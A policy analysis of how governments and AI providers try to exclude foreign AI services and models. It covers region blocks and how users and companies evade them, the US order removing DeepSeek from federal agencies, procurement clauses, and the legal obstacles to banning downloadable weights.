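Many democracies already order internet providers to block particular websites, such as those that infringe copyright. This takes much less machinery, but it can still block legitimate services by mistake. In October 2024, Italy's system for blocking pirated football streams cut off part of Google Drive. AI services often share cloud infrastructure with unrelated businesses, so blocking them by network address carries the same risk.

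### How American companies refuse customers

OpenAI does not offer its services in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Early ChatGPT users needed both an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account, according to *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024). Card numbers provide another check because they show the issuing bank's country. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking more API traffic from unsupported countries because it was still detecting requests from China.

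A region block binds only the company that imposes it. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. When OpenAI tightened its rules, Microsoft said eligible Chinese customers could still use the models through data centres outside China.

Location checks also miss a Chinese company's office in another country. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged that companies from restricted countries were still using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of such a country, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters there. The rule applies to both direct and indirect customers, and could affect ByteDance,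 Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive expected the rule to cost the company in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anthropic's reason was that the Chinese government could force companies to share data or assist its intelligence services, and better AI regulation in China would not remove that power. As worded, the rule also covers Geely's Volvo Cars, even though the US has authorised it to sell connected cars.

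The announcement does not explain how Anthropic checks who owns a customer. A large company's owners are often listed in public registers or its annual report. A small company can lie about who owns it, and its real owners may be hard to trace. For a small customer paying by card, Anthropic may have little more than a company name and a billing address.

### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy provides a rare natural experiment with a region block. When the Garante acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, OpenAI itself blocked Italian users, so Italian internet providers did not have to filter anything. OpenAI restored access four weeks later.

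The first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study compared more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. On the first two working days of the ban, the chance that an Italian user would publish a finished version of some software fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of about 2.4%, but only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. This is the source of the best-known finding about the episode, that Italian programmers' output fell by half, although the total activity of these users did not fall.

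*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) has since replaced that version. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and measures output more broadly over four working days before and after the ban. It finds no significant overall change in how much Italians produced. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer had to fix its faulty code. Experienced users closed somewhat fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks).

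These changes suggest that the block stopped some people, since programmers who had kept using ChatGPT would have had no reason to work differently. But many others looked for a way around it. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52.2 points more than expected, on a scale where 100 is the busiest day in the period. The increase faded over the next three days. That week, about 9% more Italians than expected used Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed.

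None of these figures measures how many people reached ChatGPT. Searches may have faded because people had found a VPN or had lost interest. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban's effect on programmers, also found that VPN searches rose and then returned to normal once the ban ended. It used only the first week of data because evasion might have hidden the ban's effect later on. Italy's ban was also brief, and other AI tools remained available, including GitHub's coding assistant.

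### ChatGPT's vocabulary in scientific papers

Bao and colleagues looked for evidence that people used ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI did not allow it. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of older scientific abstracts and trained software to tell the polished versions from the originals. They then ran the software on papers that scientists had posted online before peer review.

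By August 2023, ChatGPT had contributed to an estimated 22% of abstracts from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. In the first two months after its release, when it had no major competitor, its use did not differ significantly between countries with and without legal access. A gap then appeared and grew before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the general public at the end of August 2023.

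Chinese scientists may have more use for a tool that improves their English, so even more of them might have used it without the restrictions. To account for this, the study compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found slightly higher use in those without access. However, over 80% of the papers from countries without access came from China, so the result could reflect something else about Chinese science. The software also recognises only a style of writing, so it cannot show how a scientist obtained the text. A co-author abroad might have polished it, although the study counted a paper as lacking access only if none of its authors had access.

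Even so, restrictions that worked well would have left far fewer traces. The result is more striking because Chinese scientists faced both OpenAI's region block and China's own filter, though it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also predates OpenAI's stricter API checks of July 2024. Scientists have unusually strong reasons to seek out a tool that writes good English, so ordinary office workers may have been easier to stop.

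### Resellers who may not sell the real thing

Customers can get around a region block by buying from an unofficial reseller, who has accounts in a permitted country and passes on their requests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services "shadow APIs". They first checked the code behind papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched other public code for those services' addresses, and found 17 resellers and 187 papers that had used them. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where official access is restricted.

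The resellers were hard to hold to account. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and only one reseller had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

Their customers often did not get the model they paid for. The researchers tested 24 models sold by three of the resellers, using questions whose answers help identify a model. Eleven failed the test, and another three gave answers noticeably different from the official model's. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. These tests give probabilities, not proof, and the other 14 resellers might be better or worse.

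Because of the fakes, the number of people using resellers overstates how many reach the blocked model. The fakes also show that buyers, even AI researchers, can tell little about which model an API is running. An importing state might use similar tests to catch an app secretly running an excluded model, but it would need other evidence before punishing anyone.

### Companies that keep coming back

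AI companies have more to gain than most users from getting past a block. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese developers of using American models to improve their own. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is generally legitimate, but object that these companies broke the American providers' terms and got around their region blocks.

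According to the agencies, the six companies made millions of requests and received billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They used resellers, cloud companies and services that offer many models through one connection and hide the customer's identity. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another.

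The agencies publish little of their evidence, and some of their dates cannot be right. They say DeepSeek extracted data from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The broader accusation has some support from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both reported large-scale distillation by Chinese firms earlier in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), though both compete with those firms.

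If the agencies are right, Anthropic's stricter rule did not keep out the most determined users. The agencies say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released nine months after announcing the rule.

### Whom a block deters

A small inconvenience may be enough to stop casual users. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper describes an experiment in which Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Chinese internet users free tools for getting past the filter. Access alone did not lead them to seek out more uncensored information; they also needed encouragement. Someone who only wants help with a birthday speech will probably use whichever chatbot loads. But interest in getting past the filter can rise suddenly when a government blocks a service people already use. The same paper cites research showing that many Chinese users turned to circumvention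 tools after the government blocked Instagram.

Companies that face audits are easier to deter. Many forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note. A bank also needs a contract, an invoice and someone to call when a service fails, which an anonymous reseller cannot offer. This would help a certification scheme because businesses can bring an AI provider a great deal of revenue. But careful companies will still use any route the rules leave open, as Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries did before Anthropic changed its terms.

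A block does little to stop people who have a great deal to gain by evading it. Losing some accounts is a minor setback for a developer trying to catch up with its rivals. In a country that excluded unsafe AI, those evading the block might include criminals looking for a model with weak safeguards. They are among the most important people to stop, and no auditor checks which services they use.

### When the provider wants the customers

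All these leaks occurred even though the American providers were trying to keep the users out. An importing state, by contrast, would often face a foreign provider that wanted its citizens as customers.

The AI provider has most of the information needed for a good block. It can see a customer's phone number, payment card and pattern of use, while an internet provider sees little more than an encrypted connection to an address. The three US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and comparing records across companies. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. An importing state could do none of this without the foreign provider's help.

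The provider can also resist. In April 2018 Russia ordered internet companies to block Telegram, a messaging app that had refused to hand over its encryption keys. Telegram moved its traffic to addresses belonging to Amazon and Google. The Russian regulator blocked millions of those addresses, which disrupted unrelated businesses, but most Russians could still use Telegram. Russia lifted the ban in June 2020. A large AI service would be harder to move than a messaging app, because its models need specialised chips, but it could leave the models where they were and change only the addresses through which users reached them.

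Some providers would cooperate anyway, as OpenAI did in Italy. But under certification, a developer could not regain access by behaving well, so it might serve whomever it could in the meantime.

The importing state could ask the developer's government to make the developer impose a region block. But that government would be uncertified, possibly because its regulator could not reliably make AI companies follow rules.

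## Government purchasing: the US order to remove DeepSeek

A government that cannot keep a foreign AI service off its citizens' computers can still keep it off its own, because it owns the machines and writes the supply contracts. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products. The order also covers products that other companies developed with DeepSeek's technology. To identify these products, agencies depend on what their suppliers know and are willing to tell them.

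### What agencies must do

The text of Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 appears in Federal Register notice 2026-21447, which the government made public on 19 October 2026 and formally published the next day. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which quotes the order closely, gives its release date as 24 July. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) gives the date as 26 June, but *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also describes a July order.

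Agencies have to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from all purchasing, including lists of approved products and online marketplaces. They also have to remove those products from their systems immediately, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Bot Mutiny mentions other companies' products only in the removal requirement. This probably makes little difference, since an agency would gain nothing by buying a tool it had to remove immediately.

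An agency that wants to keep a product must ask for an exception in writing within 60 days of the order. It needs a "compelling justification", such as the effect on work critical to its mission, and must describe any other safeguards it could use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant the exception. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. The notice gives no rule for counting the days, and Johnson instead describes the rule as requiring a request 60 days in advance.

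Until removal is complete, the order encourages but does not require agencies to monitor their network traffic, log more activity and look for anything unusual.

The order does not cover national security systems or systems that hold the most restricted intelligence, because other officials are responsible for those. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

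Most of the risks that DHS cites come from DeepSeek's own service. Like Berlin's regulator, DHS objects that the Chinese authorities could reach data on DeepSeek's servers. Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal information, a prompt may contain sensitive government data, and security researchers found critical flaws in the iPhone app. Only one stated risk, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", clearly applies to a copy of the model running on an American company's servers. DHS may have stronger evidence that it has not published, but its public reasons make a much better case against DeepSeek's app than against every product that contains its model.

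The order is not based on the quality of China's AI regulator. It names only DeepSeek, although Johnson notes that Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen also worry American officials. An agency that replaced DeepSeek with Kimi would comply with the order while still using a Chinese model. A certification scheme would exclude all three.

China's response was verbal. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "overstretching" the concept of national security and would protect its companies' rights, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen a month later. China had less to object to than in the dispute over the EU's Cybersecurity Act, because the US order did not apply to DeepSeek's private customers. China also favours domestic suppliers in its own purchasing guidelines,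 which have steered government offices away from Intel and AMD processors since December 2023.

### The law behind the order

In 2017 DHS told agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 to that episode. The Act gave the government a standing procedure for such removals, so officials would not have to improvise for each supplier.

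The procedure begins with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several departments. Anyone inside or outside the government can refer a supplier to it. The council reviews public and secret information and can recommend an order, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The supplier gets a notice and 30 days to respond before any order is issued. It can challenge an order only in the federal appeals court in Washington.

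The Act can also apply to American suppliers. In 2026 the Defense Department removed Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. The appeals court read the Act broadly and sided with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

The Act addresses the risk that someone will sabotage a system, steal data from it or otherwise tamper with it. A government might try to use that broad reading of the Act against models from poorly regulated countries, but a lax regulator does not show that anyone intends harm. As with the powers behind the connected-car rule, certification would probably need its own law.

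### How an order travels down a supply chain

In 2025, the Director of National Intelligence issued the first public order under the Act for the intelligence agencies. It was against Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. The order took effect on 11 July but did not appear on the public exclusion list until 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), and it has no end date. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates standing contracts that many agencies buy through, then told its contractors that it would apply the order too.

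Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces the list entry, which covers Acronis and any affiliate "doing business under various names". The entry does not give those names, so a contractor has to work out for itself which companies and products are covered. It describes the basis for the order only as information that the government had relayed to Acronis.

A standard contract clause then makes contractors search for excluded products. Under the version in force when the Acronis order appeared, they had to check the exclusion list on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, at least once every three months. When they found a new order, they had to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they had sold the excluded product to the government or used it in their government work. They had to report any such sale or use within three business days, even if the contract was older than the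 order. They also had to put the same duties in their subcontracts. OPM, the federal personnel agency, notes that an overhaul of the purchasing rules has since moved and streamlined these requirements, so newer contracts may differ.

The clause has two weaknesses that matter for AI. The first is that a "reasonable inquiry" covers only information the contractor already has and does not require an audit. The second is the word "use". PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* says a contractor may neither supply an excluded product nor use it to perform the contract. But lawyers writing in The National Law Review say contractors can only guess what counts as use and whether they must report it. An engineer who asks DeepSeek to check a formula for a government bridge design might be breaking the rule.

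Suppose a civilian agency subscribes to a tool that summarises letters from the public. A reseller in Virginia holds the contract, a software company in Texas makes the tool, and a start-up generates the summaries by running DeepSeek's weights on servers in Oregon. The agency has to remove the tool even though no letters go to China.

The reseller sees DeepSeek on the exclusion list, searches its files and finds only the Texas company, which completes its inquiry. The Texas company searches too, and finds a contract with the start-up for "AI summaries". Only the start-up knows whether those summaries use DeepSeek. It might report itself if it has signed the clause, checks the list and is willing to lose the customer. If the Texas company regarded it as an ordinary software vendor and left the clause out of their contract, the start-up may have no duty to report anything.

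It is also unclear how far "developed using" extends. The Texas company might have used DeepSeek to write some of the tool's code and an American model to produce the summaries. On a wide reading, the agency would have to remove that tool too, although it doesn't run a DeepSeek model. The wider of Trager and colleagues' import rules similarly covers any AI involved in developing a product. Even an honest company might not know which chatbots its programmers had used.

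Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. An employee who learns of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and normally keeps 15% to 30% of what the government recovers.

This reward is an advantage over the connected-car rule, under which BIS has to hope for a tip, and over the TikTok law, which only the attorney general could enforce. An engineer at the start-up would have the evidence and a reason to hand it over. But the engineer would have to prove that the company knew, or recklessly avoided knowing, that its claim was false, and that the false claim mattered to the government's decision to pay. The reseller in Virginia, which searched its files and found nothing, would probably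 be safe.

### A purchasing rule for AI itself

The DeepSeek order applies to one supplier. GSA has also written a general clause for AI contracts, which took effect the day the order became public. Drafts of the clause show how hard it is to exclude AI by origin.

The March 2026 draft banned any AI component made, developed or controlled by a non-American entity, including open-source components, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The June draft asked contractors only to "maximize" their use of models that met certain tests. According to Holland & Knight (2026), these tests required that an American company develop and operate the model, that no foreign government be able to compel disclosure of government data, and that no entity controlled by an adversary government supply the core parts.

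Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected that the clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA partly agreed, and the final clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data.

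The final clause also exempts contractors from passing the rules on origin and foreign control down to suppliers of "fully open" models, meaning those whose developers have published the weights, the code and the training data. The exemption does not cover models that are only open-weight, such as DeepSeek's. A Chinese developer that published all three could therefore benefit from it. That makes some sense for security, since outsiders could inspect how the developer had trained the model. It would make less sense under a certification scheme, because publishing the data would not improve the developer's regulator.

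Contractors must make "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, collect attestations from them and report a material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The government can test the models itself. But the clause does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, so its staff can use a foreign model for work that doesn't put government data through it.

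### Other government bans

The DHS order filled a gap between earlier bans. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which Congress had passed in December 2025, requires intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their national security systems (section 6604) and gives the Defense Department a similar duty (section 1532). Section 1532 is wider than the DHS order because it also covers AI from other developers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and restricts contractors' use of such AI in their defence work.

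Several American states had acted within weeks of DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state-issued devices and state wireless networks and told contractors not to use it on the state's equipment, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The ban is easy to enforce because the state's technicians can block an app on phones they manage, but it does not cover a contractor's own laptop.

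Other countries chose similar limits. On 4 February 2025 Australia told its departments to remove DeepSeek's apps and web services from government systems and devices and to prevent anyone from reinstalling them. State-owned corporations such as Australia Post were exempt. Taiwan's ban was broader, covering ministries, state schools, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure. In South Korea, ministries including defence and trade blocked DeepSeek on their computers that month, separately from the privacy case that led to the app's removal from app stores.

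These governments mainly banned things their technicians could find, such as an app on a phone or a connection to DeepSeek's website. The American order extends to third-party products, which is more ambitious and much harder to check.

### Finding DeepSeek in a supplier's product

Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, says the main problem in tracking DeepSeek is its use in other companies' products. An agency can search its network records for connections to DeepSeek's servers, but that search will miss the Oregon start-up's tool because the traffic goes to an American cloud company. Testing the tool's answers would not settle whether it uses DeepSeek either.

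Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI, which listed more than 1,700 uses in 2024. Each entry describes what the AI does, such as sorting complaints, but doesn't have to name the model. Adding a line for the model would take little work. It would at least make the supplier name the model, and the government could later hold that answer against the supplier.

The Kaspersky ban is the best guide to what such a search can achieve. In 2017 DHS gave agencies 30 days to look for Kaspersky software and report back. That November, a DHS official told Congress that about 15% of the agencies that had reported had found some. But the directive covered only Kaspersky's own products, which technicians could recognise, and expressly left out Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. DHS has now ordered agencies to find that kind of embedded component.

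Suppliers have lied about origin before. In 2019 federal prosecutors charged Aventura Technologies, a New York company, with selling Chinese-made security equipment to the government as American-made. They alleged that it had done so for more than a decade and won over $20 million in federal contracts. One clue was that a member of the Air Force noticed Chinese characters on the screen of a body camera. The origin of an AI model that summarises letters in fluent English would probably be harder to detect.

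### How much of the market a government can close

Governments are large customers, but their purchasing rules don't directly reach most of the economy. According to the Government Accountability Office, the US federal government spent about $755 billion on contracts in fiscal 2024. That was about 2.6% of GDP, and civilian agencies accounted for less than half of the spending. Across the rich countries of the OECD, purchasing by all levels of government is about 13% of GDP. These figures include everything from fighter jets to school meals, so governments' share of AI spending could be quite different.

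A purchasing ban can reach further if it also governs contractors' non-government business, but the Supply Chain Security Act mostly does not do this. Under the council's rules, in the eCFR, private organisations may keep an excluded product unless an order applies to them as federal contractors or subcontractors. The contract clause then concerns their work for the government.

A 2018 law against Huawei and ZTE, known as section 889, is stricter. Since August 2020 it has barred agencies from signing contracts with a company that uses those firms' equipment as an important part of any system, even one unrelated to its government work. Companies with federal contracts employ about a fifth of American workers. A certification scheme that copied section 889 could therefore affect a much larger market than government purchasing alone, though small firms might give up federal work rather than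 check their systems.

Private buyers may also copy the government voluntarily. Kaspersky's North American sales fell by about a quarter in 2018, after DHS issued its directive against the company. The government's ban was probably not the only cause, since Best Buy had stopped selling Kaspersky's software a few days before the directive, amid months of news reports about the company's alleged links to Russian intelligence. In 2024, seven years after the directive, the Commerce Department banned new sales to anyone in the United States, so some private buyers had evidently kept buying the software.

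Many companies blocked DeepSeek before their governments acted. By the end of January 2025, the security company Netskope said that 52% of its customers were blocking the service completely. Customers of a security company are more cautious than most, but the figure suggests that private buyers shared governments' fears and did not need a purchasing order to act on them.

Microsoft adopted a narrower ban than the US government's. In May 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the company did not let employees use DeepSeek's app, because of the risk that data would go to China and that the answers would contain propaganda. But Microsoft had been offering DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers since January.

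## Downloadable models: can a state ban weights that are already public?

Microsoft could offer R1 to its cloud customers without DeepSeek's help because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. A downloaded model runs without its developer or a network connection, so nobody can recall it or switch it off remotely. To exclude such a model, an importing state has to find the copies, which may be renamed and built into other companies' products.

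American companies use Chinese open-weight models heavily, and US officials have considered many ways to stop this. By late November 2026, the government had restricted its own purchases and its contractors, but not ordinary private use.

### How widely American companies use them

Nobody has a reliable count, because a company can download a model without signing a contract or paying anyone. Two House committees investigated for seven months and published their findings on 20 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models.

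Other figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. An article in Lawfare puts Chinese open-weight models at about 61% of usage among the top models there in 2026, up from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024. Open Source For You puts Chinese models' share of business traffic at 45–46%. These figures show rapid growth, but they don't measure the Chinese share of American AI use. Downloads and OpenRouter customers come from many countries, and OpenRouter's data leave out companies that run a model themselves or buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

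Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told them it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

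Airbnb and DoorDash used the models in their own operations, while Anysphere built one into Cursor, a coding tool it sells to other companies. Cursor's main model, Composer 2, was built on a base model from Moonshot AI, which the public learned only when an outside developer identified it. A business that bought Cursor to avoid Chinese AI could therefore have been using Chinese AI without knowing.

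### Proposals to restrict private use

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the broadest proposal in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became famous. His bill would ban the import of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed in China, starting 180 days after it became law. It would also stop Americans from exporting AI to China, investing in Chinese AI or doing AI research with Chinese companies, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. TechInformed reported that the ban would cover downloading a model such as DeepSeek's R1, with up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies.

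The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it and had gone no further by June 2026, according to WTFVote's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025). It will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

The Trump administration considered narrower measures in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four:

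- putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist
- issuing a security advisory to discourage companies from using their models
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using the department's supply-chain powers, the basis of the connected-car rule, against Chinese open models.

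Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. In June 2026, to avoid friction with Beijing, the administration also held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, although an interagency panel had approved the additions (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026).

The Entity List would be a poor tool for blocking downloads of public weights. It restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, and someone who downloads a published file sends the company nothing of value. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, is already on the list, but in July 2026 the American company Hugging Face, which runs the leading repository of open models, used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 to investigate a cyberattack on its systems.

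The debate became more urgent in July 2026. On 8 July, Cooper (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the US government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. The model performed close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied, and discussed using emergency powers against Chinese models.

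The industry objected quickly. A letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies asked officials to preserve access to open models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other large companies sent a similar letter two days later. The White House's voluntary framework for AI developers then left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List for copying American models, as Zhou found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

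Even the House committees did not recommend a general ban. Their chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Most of Airbnb's and DoorDash's uses would remain legal.

### Emergency powers and informational materials

A president who wanted to act without Congress would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Act exempts "information or informational materials". The president may not use it to regulate or prohibit their import, directly or indirectly, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

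In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok, partly because of this exemption. They reasoned that TikTok carried informational materials and that the restrictions would regulate those materials at least indirectly. A developer could argue that model weights are also informational materials, since they are published as a digital file and contain a compressed record of what the model learned from text.

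The government could reply that weights are closer to a machine part than to a publication, because people don't read or watch them as they do books and films. It has already used the same Act against software in cars and against Kaspersky's antivirus program. But these are imperfect precedents, because neither product writes essays or answers questions about history.

The Act covers only property in which a foreigner has an interest. That limit mattered in the case of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that hides where payments come from. The Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022, and the code-sharing site GitHub removed the service's code. The Treasury then clarified that Americans could still copy and publish the code. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the service's self-running programs, which nobody could alter or control, were not property and so fell outside the Act.

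Chinese developers have a clearer interest in their models than anyone had in those programs. They attach licences to the weights, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, and the government's case would be weaker if a developer gave up every claim to its model.

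A company could also file a complaint with the US International Trade Commission, which can exclude imports that infringe American intellectual property. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends this for companies that believe a Chinese developer copied their model. But in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's power covers material goods and not digital files sent over the internet. The commission therefore probably couldn't block downloads of a model's weights, though it could stop a hard drive containing them at the border.

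Congress could avoid all these limits by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024, but the law would still have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

### Are weights speech?

The argument that the US constitution protects model weights goes back to the 1990s, when the government restricted the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program and won before a panel of appeals judges. The court later withdrew that opinion and the government settled, but other courts accepted that the constitution can protect source code, the form of a program that people write and read. EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, applies the same principle to AI models.

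Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this misreads the cases. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but even an expert cannot understand a model by reading the billions of numbers that make up its weights. The weights mainly control what a machine does. He accepts that users may have a right to run a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its code is unreadable. But he thinks that right would rarely protect the distribution of weights, since most people use models through a cloud service.

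An article in Lawfare argues, by contrast, that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, a test that few restrictions survive. Vagle, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), considers the question unsettled but still recommends that any licensing system for weights include free-speech protections.

Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, would probably have no First Amendment rights to assert, but its American users would. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law burdened their right to receive it.

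The government would cite the Supreme Court's decision to uphold the TikTok law. But according to *Bigger than TikTok*, federal courts have upheld such restrictions without a consistent test for the rights of foreign-controlled speakers. The Court's reasoning also applies poorly to open weights. It relied on the danger that China would collect data about Americans, but companies can run open weights on American servers, as Airbnb does with Qwen, and the House committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk. A certification law would have to rely on public safety instead, and the government would then need to explain why it allowed equally capable American models whose weights anyone can download.

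### Who could be ordered to refuse

**Repositories** are the easiest to order to remove models. Hugging Face is an American company and could remove files from named developers. But it hosts more than two million public models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), and many are altered versions uploaded by other users. A user can rename a banned model and post it again. Copies also circulate through other repositories and through torrents, in which users send files directly to one another, as Tom's Hardware notes. Removal would make the models less convenient to get and slow the spread of new ones, but an engineer who wanted a copy would still find one.

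Cloud companies are more promising for enforcing a ban, especially on the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even if compressed to half a byte each. To run the model at a useful speed, a computer needs to hold most of those parameters in fast memory. No ordinary home computer can do that, so most users must rent specialised chips or send requests to a company that has them.

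A cloud company could drop Chinese models from its own catalogue in a day. It knows much less about what customers install on the servers they rent. To find Chinese models there, it would have to inspect private files, which many customers would not tolerate, or make customers declare what they run. Customers could also move to a cloud company abroad, and people can run the smaller versions of Qwen on a laptop without using a cloud company at all.

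A state can also order companies not to use the models, wherever they got them. Large companies already keep the records needed to enforce such an order. DoorDash could tell investigators how many Chinese model families it had deployed and roughly how long it would take to replace them. A public company that lied about this would risk an employee reporting it. A ten-person start-up might keep no record of the models it uses and might never hear from a regulator.

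A ban is almost impossible to enforce against individuals, even with a 20-year prison sentence. The state would have to search people's computers for a file that looks like any other large file, and the searches would do more harm than most of the models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Slashdot, considers it ultimately impossible to ban models whose weights are freely available online. He is right about possession, but less so about commercial use by large companies, which accounts for most of the money.

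### Finding a banned model inside a product

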